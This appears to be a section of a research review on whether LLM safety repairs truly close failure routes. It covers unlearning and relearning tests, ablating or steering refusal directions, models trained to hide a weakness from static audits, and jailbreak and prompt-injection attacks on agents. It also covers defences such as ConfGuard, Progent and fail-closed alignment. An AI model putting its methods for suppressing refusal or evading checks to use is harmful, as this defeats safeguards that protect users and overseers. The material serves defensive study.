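In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) come closer to the missing control. They trained language models from scratch, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used a classifier to rank the training documents by medical content, then removed the highest-ranked ones until they had cut 20% of the text. A model trained on the rest still saw a little medicine, because the classifier missed some documents.

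Their own method, also called DETER, adds suppression during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered text, it takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which makes the model less likely to produce their words. For comparison, the researchers applied RMU to the filtered model after training, using the same amount of medical text. They also tried a finer filter that hides individual medical words.

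The relearning test then trained each model on medical papers from the PubMed archive. Recovery meant predicting unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model that had received no such retraining. For each model, Glarou and Jaggi used whichever training settings recovered fastest. That matters for the same reason as in an adaptive attack, since a poorly chosen learning rate could make any model look resistant. These are the results for the largest models, with about 1 billion parameters:

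| Method | Rise in error on medical questions before retraining | PubMed tokens to recovery | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million | 1.0 |
| Filtering words | 3.04 | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| DETER | 4.09 | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The second column measures error as loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer less probability. The figures show how far this loss exceeds the unfiltered model's loss.

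The filtered model recovered fastest, after only 100,000 tokens, or about 0.0005% of the text it had trained on. Yet among the models that used no further suppression, only the word-filtered one had seen less medicine. Fast recovery therefore can't by itself show that the knowledge was hidden in the weights. A model with a broad grasp of language and biology may learn enough medicine from 100,000 tokens to meet the threshold. Some of the gain may also come from learning how PubMed papers are written, because the unfiltered model that sets the threshold hadn't practiced on them.

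Glarou and Jaggi describe later unlearning as easy to undo, and the 0.15 million tokens needed to undo RMU fit that description. But they applied RMU to a model that had little medical knowledge to hide, so the figure doesn't measure how fast a model that had fully learned medicine would recover. Testing whether RMU hides knowledge would require applying it to the unfiltered model and comparing that model's recovery with the filtered model's. A much faster recovery would be evidence that the knowledge had survived RMU.

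The second column also predicted recovery time poorly. Before retraining, the RMU model did worse on medical questions than the DETER model, yet it recovered with about a fourteenth of the tokens. Glarou and Jaggi found a clearer example in a smaller experiment, using a model with 113 million parameters. Training software keeps running averages of past updates, and they compared two versions of suppression, one that shared these averages with ordinary training and one that kept its own. Sharing raised the loss on PubMed text by 10.99, compared with 0.47 for separate averages. The two versions then needed almost the same amount of retraining, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as filtering alone, though each was retrained only once. Nearly all the extra damage from sharing disappeared within the first few steps.

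### Slow recovery is not proof of absence

DETER's 2.09 million tokens may partly reflect its model knowing less medicine than the others, because the suppression could have removed what the filtered model learned from documents the classifier had missed. But missing knowledge has to be learned only once, so if a suppressed model takes longer than one that never had the knowledge, something is probably making the learning itself harder. Glarou and Jaggi leave to future work whether their models differ in how much medical knowledge they retain or in how they organise it.

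Sondej and colleagues tried many unlearning techniques in hundreds of small experiments, and retraining typically undid the effect immediately. Intervening worked best in the first layer of the network's feed-forward blocks, probably because changes there can switch neurons off. Gradient training cannot update the weights into or out of a neuron that stays inactive. Retraining would then be slow even if those weights still held the old knowledge, and an input or edit that reactivated the neuron could bring the knowledge back.

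Sondej and colleagues' own method, MUDMAN, is designed to reach such dormant knowledge. It repeatedly copies the model, trains the copy to relearn the forget set, and uses the copy to work out how to change the main model. It also drops any change that would harm other abilities. By their measure, it outperformed an earlier method of this type by 40%. They say they can't yet tell whether it removes capabilities or only makes them harder to recover, and they recommend using Deeb and Roger's test with separate facts to find out. That test would also be useful because they tuned each method over hundreds of trials to score well after one fixed kind of retraining, so the score may overstate resistance to other kinds, much as training on four attack families can overstate resistance to ten.

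### If users cannot retrain the model

A company that offers its model only through a website can reasonably argue that failures that return after retraining don't concern its users, who can send text but cannot change the weights. The first section defined removal as meaning that no input in a stated class still produces the failure. Retraining is not an input, and it produces a different model. If knowledge returns only after retraining, there may be no prompt that can elicit it, in which case the route is closed for users even though the information is still in the weights.

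If the failure comes back after retraining or compression in a properly controlled test, that is a reason to look harder for prompts that trigger it without either. According to Sondej and colleagues, researchers have brought back supposedly removed capabilities for every existing unlearning method, by means that include jailbreaks, worked examples in the prompt and fine-tuning.

The reply fails completely for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. The number of tokens to recovery directly measures how much retraining an attacker must do, and even DETER's 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the model's original training text. The experiments covered models of up to about 1 billion parameters and one harmless subject, so they don't show how much retraining a large model would need to recover a dangerous subject.

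Fine-tuning services are an intermediate case. Yang and colleagues note that companies such as OpenAI let customers train a hosted model on their own data. The provider can screen uploads for the forbidden facts, but that wouldn't stop a customer who uploads only harmless instructions. Training on such instructions revived many of the facts in the Qwen model that had undergone gradient ascent.

The developer may also undo a repair by training the model further or compressing it for release. Benign training reduced misaligned answers in the models that had learned from insecure code, but the Qwen result shows that harmless data can reverse a repair. A test run on the full-precision model straight after unlearning would miss both kinds of reversal, so the developer has to repeat the test on the version that users will receive.

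## Can interventions inside the model show whether the route survives?

Retraining and compression change a model's weights. A tester can also leave the weights unchanged and alter the model's intermediate calculations while it runs. The tester can then switch a suspected failure route on or off and see what the model does.

### Reading and changing activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token of text. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers, each of which produces 2,304 numbers per token. Each list is a point in a 2,304-dimensional space, and some directions in that space correspond to something a person would recognise, such as whether a request is harmful.

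Researchers often find a direction by subtraction. They average the activations over a set of harmful requests, subtract the average over harmless ones, and scale the result to a length of 1. If v is an activation and d the direction, the two basic ways of changing the model are

ablation: v′ = v − (v · d) d

steering: v′ = v + c d

where v · d measures how strongly the direction is present and c sets the strength of the push. Ablation deletes the direction from the activation, and steering adds more of it. A third technique, activation patching, copies activations from one run of a model into another.

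A probe, by contrast, only reads activations. If it can predict from a prompt's activations whether a jailbreak will succeed, the activations contain information related to success, but the model may not use it. To learn what a behaviour depends on, a tester has to change something and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### Blocking and activating the route

To test whether a route causes a failure, the tester blocks the route on inputs that normally trigger the failure and checks whether the failure stops. They also activate the route on harmless inputs and check whether the failure appears.

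The hypothetical model from the first section obeyed any text that claimed to come from its operator. Suppose a tester finds a direction in the model's activations that is strong whenever the model reads such a claim. If the model's obedience depends on this direction, ablating it should stop attacks from all ten families, and adding it while the model reads an ordinary quoted command should make the model obey. The tester then repeats both steps on the repaired models. Adding the direction would probably still make Model A obey, because its training only taught it to recognise four kinds of attack, but would have little effect on Model B. The tester has to estimate the direction again for each repaired model, because fine-tuning can shift it. If the tester used an outdated direction that no longer had any effect, Model A would look like Model B.

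In the notation of the first section, activating a route by hand sets r to 1, so the resulting failure rate is an estimate of h, which ordinary attack tests cannot provide.

The best-known use of the two-way test is on refusal, which is a safeguard rather than a failure. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Andy Arditi and colleagues, extracted one direction from each of several chat models. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the direction at every layer and token disabled most of these refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions.

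Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, connected this refusal signal to jailbreaks. The suspected failure route is that an attack weakens the signal until the model treats a harmful request as harmless. They collected successful jailbreaks of three models, produced by four methods: an automated suffix search, a language model that rewrites requests, a genetic algorithm, and human-written templates. To block the route, they reset the signal to its average value on the same requests without the attack. They report that this effectively disabled all four methods without degrading the models' output quality.

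To activate the route, they ablated the signal on plain harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. They repeated this after two kinds of safety training. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to refuse a collection of harmful requests. Their own method, ReFAT, does the same while ablating the refusal signal during part of the training. The table gives attack-success rates, averaged over three judge models:

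| Model | Plain requests | Suffix search | Refusal signal ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.4% | 27.1% | 53.3% |
| with refusal training | 4.9% | 28.3% | 50.8% |
| with ReFAT | 7.6% | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.1% | 63.5% | 85.6% |
| with refusal training | 13.5% | 57.5% | 70.0% |
| with ReFAT | 5.8% | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 28.7% | 61.4% | 92.8% |
| with refusal training | 5.1% | 54.7% | 44.2% |
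| with ReFAT | 5.2% | 11.6% | 18.8% |

Refusal training eliminated 53% to 82% of the harmful answers to plain requests, but ablating the signal still produced harmful answers in 44% to 70% of cases, and suffix search worked nearly as often as before. A developer who tested only plain requests would therefore have overestimated the repair. The rate under ablation hardly changed on Llama but fell by half on Gemma, so the training did weaken the route in Gemma, though not enough to stop suffix search.

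ReFAT's low rates in the last column are less impressive than they look, because its training used much the same perturbation as the test. The suffix search is a fairer comparison, and its success rate fell by 51% to 81%. Some attacks that still worked on Llama moved the conversation into Italian or slang, whereas Yu and colleagues had used English instructions to find the signal. Restoring the signal during those attacks would help show whether they use the same route. If the model then refused, the attacks would still depend on weakening the signal.

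### When a real route looks unimportant

Blocking a route can have little effect even if that route can cause the failure by itself. Suppose every test input activates two routes, each of which independently produces the failure 90% of the time. The failure rate is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%. Blocking both routes lowers it to zero, but blocking either one alone lowers it only to 90%, so a tester who blocked them one at a time would credit each with nine percentage points.

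Real networks can be harder to interpret because a backup may do little until something disables the main route. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer increased its effect and partly made up for the loss. Earlier work on the small model GPT-2 found "backup heads" that behave similarly. The drop after an ablation therefore reflects both what the component did and how well the rest of the network compensated.

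*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) argues that this usually leaves the most important components visible, because the compensation is incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. But borderline components can be misclassified, and in some cases the network compensates fully or even overcompensates. The review of related work in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to remove the main components first and then measure which others have become more important. In the example above, the second route's apparent contribution would rise from nine points to ninety.

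Ablation can also make an unimportant route look necessary by damaging the model. In early experiments, Yu and colleagues found that setting the refusal signal to zero badly degraded performance, possibly because harmless prompts don't normally put it near zero, so they set it to its average value on harmless prompts. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives a clearer example from GPT-OSS-20B. Ablating one candidate direction eliminated refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent. Ablating another turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers. A tester who counted refusals without reading the output would have concluded that the first direction controlled refusal.

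### Models built to pass the usual tests

A static audit observes a model's outputs or activations without changing them. Jiang and colleagues use "audit gap" for weakness that static audits miss but that appears once a tester changes the model's weights or activations. To show that such a gap is possible, they took three small models with ordinary safety training, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They trained a copy of each to refuse harmful requests in normal operation but comply when someone added a particular small vector to its activations at one middle layer. Further training terms kept each copy's ordinary behaviour close to the base model's.

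The copies passed the static audits. They gave harmful answers to direct requests no more often than their bases did and answered harmless questions roughly as well. A probe trained on the base model's activations separated refusals from harmful answers almost perfectly on both versions, so it did not reveal that the copy was different.

In the main intervention, the researchers searched for a harmful perturbation separately for each of 100 requests. Each perturbation could change the activations at the chosen layer by up to 6% of their usual size, and its purpose was to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to help. The layer and size limit were the same as for the vector used in training, but the search was not given that vector's direction. For comparison, the researchers applied random perturbations of the same size.

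| Test (base model / built copy) | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests | 0% / 0% | 1.7% / 0% | 13.3% / 5.0% |
| Harmful answers under targeted perturbation | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Harmful answers under random perturbation | 1% / 0% | 5% / 1% | 12% / 7% |
| Latent Vulnerability Score | 0.22 / 0.56 | 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.08 / 0.22 |
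| Fine-tuning steps to 80% harmful answers, familiar data | 10.0 / 5.0 | 16.7 / 5.0 | 25.0 / 5.0 |
| Fine-tuning steps to 80% harmful answers, new data | 20.0 / 13.3 | 11.7 / 5.0 | 18.3 / 5.0 |

The random perturbations rule out the simpler explanation that the copies were fragile and any disturbance would have broken them. On Gemma and Llama, a random change left the copy refusing almost everything, while a targeted change of equal size produced harmful answers to most requests. The evidence from Qwen is weaker because the targeted search already broke its base model on 48% of requests.

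Steering gave a similar result. Jiang and colleagues pushed the activations towards those of an openly harmful version of the same model, again by 6%. At the chosen layer, the Gemma copy's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 96%, while its base stayed at 0%. This mostly confirms that the training worked, since the copy had learned to respond to that direction. Activation patching is more informative about where the harmful answer begins. Inserting each copy's middle-layer activations into its unmodified base made the base give harmful answers 17% of the time on Gemma, 55% on Llama and 43% on Qwen. When the researchers inserted the base's own activations instead, the rates were 0%, 2% and 13%. The copies' activations could therefore already lead to a harmful answer by the middle of the network, on requests that the copies themselves refused.

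The Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS) measures how much safety a model loses for a given amount of perturbation. For one prompt it is

LVS = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001)

where y is the model's normal answer, y′ its answer under a perturbation δ, ‖δ‖ the size of the perturbation, and S a harmlessness score from a separate model. If a perturbation of size 19 lowers the harmlessness score by 1.5, the LVS is about 1.5 / 3.0, or 0.5. The score for the whole model is the median over prompts. The copies scored 2.5 to 3.1 times higher than their bases, although the difference for Qwen was within the range that chance could produce when the researchers compared the two versions prompt by prompt.

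A model that already gives harmful answers has an LVS near zero, because it has no safety left to lose. The score also depends on the size of a model's activations, so it can be used to compare a model with its own repaired version, but not to compare Gemma with Llama. At the layer that first encodes the input text, the Llama copy scored 25.4, which the researchers attribute to the scale of that layer rather than to the weakness they had trained into the model.

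The fine-tuning experiment works like a relearning test. The copies reached 80% harmful answers sooner than their bases, even when the harmful training data came from a collection not used to build them. The researchers tested each model only every five steps, so the actual difference could be larger or smaller than the one in the table. The copies had also been trained to give harmful answers with the vector added when they were built, so it is unsurprising that they needed less training to give them without it.

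The claim that static audits could not tell the models apart depends on how thorough those audits were. The jailbreak test had only 15 prompts, built from six simple templates. The Llama copy failed on five prompts and its base on none (p = 0.0625). The Gemma copy did slightly better than its base, so Jiang and colleagues treat the differences as chance. A test with 200 jailbreaks might have distinguished the Llama copy from its base without access to its activations.

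The probe also failed partly because it read the activations of the response, and a refusal produces much the same activations in either model. It could have detected a large difference at the last token of the request. On a scale where the base model is 0 and the openly harmful model is 1, the copies scored 0.98 or 0.99 at that token in the middle layer, though an auditor would need a harmful version of the model to construct that scale. In earlier work on sleeper agents, simple probes did detect hidden tendencies.

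### One route or many?

The causal test is easiest to use if many attacks depend on one route, as Yu and colleagues believe they do. Besides restoring the refusal signal, they measured how each of their four attack methods moved the activations. The movement opposed the refusal direction far more than chance would predict. If they are right, a repair that protected the signal could stop many attack families at once.

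Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, studied 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained probes to predict from a prompt's last token whether a jailbreak would succeed. When the probes had seen examples of every method, their accuracy was above 80% on three of the five models and at least 70% on the other two. They then trained new probes, each time leaving out one of the ten most successful methods, and tested them on the omitted method. For four of the models, average accuracy on the omitted methods ranged from 41% to 64%, depending on the type of probe. Guessing would give about 50%. The probes did better only on Ministral 8B, which had no specific safety training, with averages of 74% to 79%.

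Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to guide changes to the activations, which is better evidence that the features affect behaviour. Without any change, the five models complied with an average of 21.0% of plain harmful requests. Changes guided by a non-linear probe could raise this to 41.0% or lower it to 4.8%. Changes guided by linear probes had smaller effects, raising it to 27.8% or lowering it to 15.2%. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features, and that a single direction cannot represent all of them.

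However, a probe's failure on a new attack method is fairly weak evidence of a separate route. A probe learns whatever best separates successes from failures in its training data, which may be a quirk of those attacks even if a signal shared across attack methods is also present. A new method could also shift all the activations past the probe's cut-off, so that its accuracy collapses even though it still ranks the prompts correctly. Kirch and colleagues say there may be universal features that their probes could not capture.

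Both findings could be right, because a role-play and a string of meaningless characters might disturb different features of the model but both succeed by weakening the same refusal signal. A probe would then detect the differences, and restoring the signal would stop both attacks. Repeating the restoration experiment on each of the 35 methods would show how many depend on that signal. Any method that still worked with the signal restored would need another explanation.

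Later work makes it less likely that every model has just one such signal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating a direction taken from safety refusals largely eliminated those refusals, but models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in some other categories, such as incomplete requests. A direction drawn from all 11 categories suppressed refusal much more broadly, which suggests a large shared component with smaller specialised ones. The failed search for a single direction in GPT-OSS-20B suggests that refusal is even more distributed in that model. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two further results. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could each control refusal, and Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal.

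In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tried to block individual jailbreaks in Llama 2 7B Chat. They used attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features influence one another on a given prompt. They compared the graphs for 30 pairs of prompts, one harmless and one a jailbreak, and identified features that became active only under attack. Four of the 30 jailbreaks succeeded. For each of these four, they set the three most active attack-only features to zero, but the model did not go back to refusing in any case. They infer that the attacks work through many redundant features.

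The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. An ablation that worked half the time would still fail on all four attacks about 6% of the time, and the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 53%. The three features made up only about 15% of the newly active total, and the researchers chose them because they were active, without first measuring their effect on the output. The graphs also covered only the early layers. Wagle and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

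Their other evidence is a correlation of 0.46 between an attack's success and how far it changed the paths through the graph. When they extended the analysis to 500 more pairs, in which the two prompts were on unrelated topics, the measure was exactly zero for every pair because the graphs had almost no paths in common. Even if a jailbreak's effect is spread over dozens of features, those features may form one route. To show that there are several routes, a tester would have to find a change that stops some attacks but not others.

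### From a perturbation to a real attack

Jiang and colleagues built the weakness in on purpose, so their main results don't show how common it is. To look for naturally occurring cases, they ran similar tests on five published models, with 60 harmful requests each. They steered each model along its own refusal direction, towards compliance.

| Rate of harmful answers | Direct requests | Targeted perturbation | Random perturbation | Steering | Random steering |
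|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (weakened safeguards) | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

None of the four safety-trained models looked like the built copies. The only clear difference between steering and the random control was on Qwen, where steering produced 16 harmful answers and the control produced eight. This is mildly reassuring about those four models, but the survey did not test any model before and after a repair, so it cannot show whether common repairs create or leave such gaps.

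A sceptic could also object that a large enough change to the activations will break any model, and the results support this. When Jiang and colleagues perturbed the built Qwen copy at four times the usual strength, even a random direction at the model's most sensitive layer produced harmful answers to 92% of requests. At that strength, the test gives no evidence about a particular route. A perturbation is informative only if a random one of the same size has little effect, and if the tester applies the same size limit to the model before the repair.

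No particular intervention size separates safe models from vulnerable ones. In the survey, a 6% push at one layer made Llama 3 8B give harmful answers to 8% of requests. Yu and colleagues obtained 53.3% from the same model by ablating its refusal signal across all layers. The requests and judges differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the strength and extent of the intervention. A developer can therefore report that a repair made a model harder to break at a stated size, but a low rate at that size doesn't prove that the route is gone.

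The most serious objection, which also applies to retraining, is that users of a hosted model can write prompts but cannot edit its activations. If no prompt activates the route, they cannot use it, even though a perturbation still produces the failure.

Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of weakness go together. Jiang and colleagues ran the same automated suffix search on the built copy of a Llama model and on its base. The search produced harmful answers to 13 of 25 requests on the copy and 4 of 25 on the base. When it got the model to begin by agreeing, it took a median of 21 steps on the copy and 166 on the base. The researchers ran this test on only one architecture and do not claim that prompting alone is enough in general.

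Yu and colleagues' comparison of defences gives less consistent results. They tested ReFAT and three other forms of adversarial training on Llama 3 8B. R2D2 trains the model on a changing pool of harmful requests that the suffix search has optimised. Continuous adversarial training perturbs the numbers that represent the input tokens, and latent adversarial training perturbs activations deeper in the model.

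| Llama 3 8B with | Refusal signal ablated | Request rewritten by another model | Suffix search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | 45.0% | 20.7% | 9.1% |
| R2D2 | 43.9% | 19.4% | 22.5% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 36.5% | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | 11.5% | 13.3% |

The defences rank in the same order under ablation as against rewritten requests. The order changes against the suffix search, where the model most vulnerable to ablation was the most resistant, though only slightly more so than continuous adversarial training and ReFAT.

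A model that withstands perturbations to its internals can still fail against prompts. The Llama model with circuit breakers gave no harmful answers under any intervention in the survey by Jiang and colleagues. But Nasr and colleagues attacked the same type of defence with prompts from a trained attacker and succeeded on every request in a standard set. The survey's perturbations were small and acted on one middle layer, so they could easily have missed whatever those prompts exploited.

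## What does evidence that a route was closed look like?

The clearest cases of a closed route are systems where developers took a decision away from the language model, so persuading the model no longer changes what the system does. It is harder to show that training has closed a route inside a model.

### A decision the model no longer makes

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a defence for agents that plan industrial machine maintenance. A separate program predicts from sensor readings how many more operating cycles a machine will last. A language model reads the prediction, looks up the relevant procedure and issues a work order with one of three urgency levels: maintain now, inspect, or no action. An attacker can plant instructions in the documents the model retrieves, or alter the sensor readings slightly to make the prediction wrong.

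ConfGuard runs a monitor before the model and a validator after it. The monitor compares each prediction of remaining life with the machine's own history. Remaining life cannot rise, and it cannot fall by more than one cycle per cycle of use, so a prediction that breaks these limits by more than a set margin goes to a person. The validator applies a fixed rule to the range of lifetimes the prediction allows: maintain now if the whole range is below 25 cycles, take no action if it is all above 60, and inspect otherwise. If the model chose differently, the validator rejects the order. The model gets one more try with a restricted set of actions, and after that a person decides.

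Suppose the range for one machine is 42.1 to 97.9 cycles, and a planted service bulletin causes the model to order immediate replacement. The model may still correctly report the predicted life as 70 cycles, so a check on that number would find nothing wrong. The validator rejects the order because the rule gives "inspect".

Arunkumar and his co-authors tested the checks with the model Qwen3-14B on simulated turbofan engines. These are the attack-success rates:

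| | Planted text that changes the urgency | Planted text that changes another field | Altered sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive prompt, no checks | 29% | 18% | 54% |
| Monitor only | 26% | 16% | 8% |
| Validator only | 0% | 18% | 88% |
| Both checks | 0% | 16% | 12% |

The paper warns against reading the fall from 29% to zero as a measure of resistance. It counts an attack on the urgency level as successful if it makes the level differ from the rule's, but the validator rejects every order of that kind, so the rate is zero by construction. Only a software fault, such as a garbled order slipping past the validator, could have made it higher, and the model produced no garbled orders in 8,400 calls. The 29% comes from a system in which the model's answer decides the urgency level, whereas the rule decides it in the system that scored zero, whatever the model answers.

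The model was as likely to follow the planted text as before. The researchers recorded its answers once and applied each combination of checks to the recording, so the 29% and the 0% come from the same first answers. Four other open models, given the same prompt, followed the planted text between 1% and 31% of the time, and the validator reduced each rate to zero. An operator could switch to a model that follows planted text more often without reopening this route.

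The model also can no longer change the decision. On queries with no attack, Qwen3-14B chose a different action from the rule 41% of the time, mostly an inspection, and the validator overruled it each time. If the rule or the prediction is wrong, the model's caution no longer helps.

### Taking a check out

Removing one check and repeating the same attacks is the system-level counterpart of ablation. The model and the other check stay the same, so a change in the success rate shows what the removed check was doing. Without the validator, attacks on the urgency level succeed 26% of the time, up from zero. This is slightly below the original 29% because the monitor sends about 8% of cases to a person even when nobody has tampered with the sensors. Without the monitor, sensor attacks succeed 88% of the time, while attacks on the urgency level stay at zero.

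That 88% is well above the 54% for a system with no checks. With the altered readings, the rule required immediate maintenance in every attacked case. Without checks, the model chose an inspection in 102 of 300 cases, which happened to be safe. The validator treated those inspections as errors and instructed the model to choose the level that matched the false prediction. A developer who installed only the validator and tested only planted text would have seen a drop from 29% to zero and missed the rise of 34 percentage points for altered readings.

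With the monitor running, the validator raises the success rate of sensor attacks only from 8% to 12%. A part's effect can depend heavily on which other parts are present, which is a good reason to test the parts separately as well as together.

Neither check protects the other fields in the work order. Planted text that changes a part number, a technician's qualification or a service window succeeds 16% of the time with the checks and 18% without them, and that small drop comes from cases the monitor escalates for other reasons. The researchers chose to protect the urgency level because they put the cost of a missed failure at $50,000 and the cost of errors in the other fields at roughly $100 to $2,000. A further check, which traces whether a value came from retrieved text, reduced the success rate of these attacks to zero but sent 24% of the affected cases to a person.

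The sensor route is narrower but still open. An attacker who knows the thresholds and has one attempt could cause a false alarm for 4.6% of the readings from healthy machines. One who shifts the readings gradually could do so for 63.8%, because each prediction the monitor accepts becomes part of the history it uses to check the next. An attacker who only wants disruption could get 96.1% of cases sent to a person by making them look suspicious.

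Arunkumar and colleagues can therefore claim that planted text cannot change the urgency level the system acts on, provided that the software works and the attacker can't alter the rule or the sensor data. This is a removal claim as defined in the first section. It covers a stated class of inputs and applies only to the system.

### Rules on which tools an agent may use

Progent applies a similar idea to agents that use tools. Before each tool call, it checks the tool's name and arguments against rules meant to allow only what the task needs. The Progent paper reports that this lowered attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The check is ordinary software, but a language model writes the rules and may loosen them after reading what a tool returns.

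Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, aimed an attack at that weak point. Their template presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already approved, in the hope that the rule-writing model would permit it. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the rules, and ran every condition three times:

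| AgentDojo setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The workspace tasks don't help the comparison, because the undefended agent ignored the injections there. Excluding those tasks, the mean attack-success rates are about 39%, 6% and 4%. Banking gives the clearest evidence that the rules stopped attacks, since the agent completed 31.9% of its legitimate tasks both with and without Progent. In Slack, that share fell from 47.5% to 20.8% with Progent, so part of the drop in successful attacks may have occurred because the agent got less done overall.

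The 2.6% success rate is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks. A template designed to beat Progent did worse on average than the standard attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that wording meant to look harmless to the rule-writing model may also have made the agent less likely to follow it. They did not run the template against the undefended agent. If it had succeeded only 5% of the time there, 2.6% against Progent would be little evidence that the defence works.

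The template was also written by hand and stayed fixed, whereas the searches described earlier, which broke 12 defences, kept revising their attacks. Narisetty and colleagues say their result is consistent with rules outside the model being harder to defeat than detectors, but that one template on one weak model doesn't establish this. They work for a company that builds security tools on this approach, and they describe the results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed.

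Progent's claim is also less complete than ConfGuard's because text can still influence the model that writes Progent's rules, whereas nothing an attacker writes can reach ConfGuard's rule. Persuasion might therefore still matter in Progent. An attacker may also be able to reach the goal using only tools the rules allow, and Narisetty and colleagues name testing this as the next experiment.

Some tasks make it impossible to separate untrusted text completely from the agent's actions. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar, the email has to affect what the agent does. Rules that restrict actions also don't stop a poisoned document from leading the agent to write a misleading summary. In both cases, safety still depends partly on how susceptible the model is to manipulation by the text it reads.

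### Several refusal signals instead of one

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* tries to make the model itself more robust. It calls current models fail-open because suppressing a single refusal signal is often enough to make them comply with harmful requests. A fail-closed model would keep refusing after losing any one signal.

The training has three steps, which the researchers repeat ten times. They find a direction in the activations whose ablation stops the model from refusing. They then ablate that direction, together with those from all earlier rounds, at every layer and token. With the ablation in force, they train the model to refuse harmful requests, while a second part of the training keeps its ordinary answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. After k rounds, the ablation formula from the previous section becomes

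v′ = v − (v · q₁) q₁ − … − (v · qₖ) qₖ

where q₁ to qₖ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together cover the k directions found so far. Since the old signals are unavailable, the model has to find another way to refuse.

On five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the repair lowered the average success rate of six prompt-based jailbreaks by 90.3% to 97.3%. The best evidence comes from the automated suffix search, whose success rate fell by 94% to 98%. The researchers ran this attack directly against each repaired model, and it was the only one of the six that they had not used when choosing which training round to keep.

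These rates don't show that redundancy is the reason. Latent adversarial training, which isn't designed to build several refusal signals, averaged 2.1% on the same tests. The new method averaged 1.6%, and the difference may be due to chance (p = 0.051). The case for redundancy therefore depends on the paper's internal experiments.

In the main test, ablating all ten directions in the repaired Llama 3 8B raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model trained with just the newest direction ablated in each round, ablating its ten directions raised the rate to 97%. This is good evidence that ablating the directions jointly during training made the difference. However, the test uses the same perturbation the model was trained against, which was also a weakness of the ReFAT results.

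A second test used an optimiser to search for the single direction with the strongest effect on refusal. Ablating the direction it found made the repaired Llama model give harmful answers 17.0% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the original. Ablating this one direction did more damage than ablating all ten from training, which suggests that some refusals still depend on a signal those ten do not cover. On the three other models in this test, the rate was at most 1.5%. The ten directions also do not all work as safeguards. In the Llama model, five were barely active on harmful requests, and only three could make the model refuse most harmless requests when the researchers added them one at a time.

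The paper includes a particularly clear test of an open route, though on a rival defence, a form of refusal training. An attack that scrambles the request succeeded 82.0% of the time on Gemma 2 9B both before and after this training. In the trained model, the attack weakened the refusal signal by 96.4%. Restoring the signal cut the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80.0%. The attack therefore still depended on suppressing the refusal signal after training. The same attack succeeds 21.5% of the time on the fail-closed version of Gemma 2 9B. Restoring the refusal signals there would show whether the remaining successes use the old route.

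The protection is uneven against attacks other than the six main jailbreaks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues. This succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on the repaired Llama 3 8B, although the six jailbreaks averaged 0.5% on the same model. On the two Gemma models and Qwen 2.5 14B, prefilling succeeded at most 5.5% of the time. Another attack tries random misspellings and changes of capitalisation. After 7,200 attempts per request, it succeeded on 14% of requests to the repaired Llama 2 7B, compared with 98% on the original.

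Prefilling requires control over the start of the reply, which anyone running an open-weight model has but users of a hosted chat product may not. The Llama result shows that the model can still produce the harmful answers once something gets it past the point of refusing. The method largely closes the route in which a prompt weakens one refusal signal, but it does not remove that ability. The paper states that it does not fully explain why the method works.

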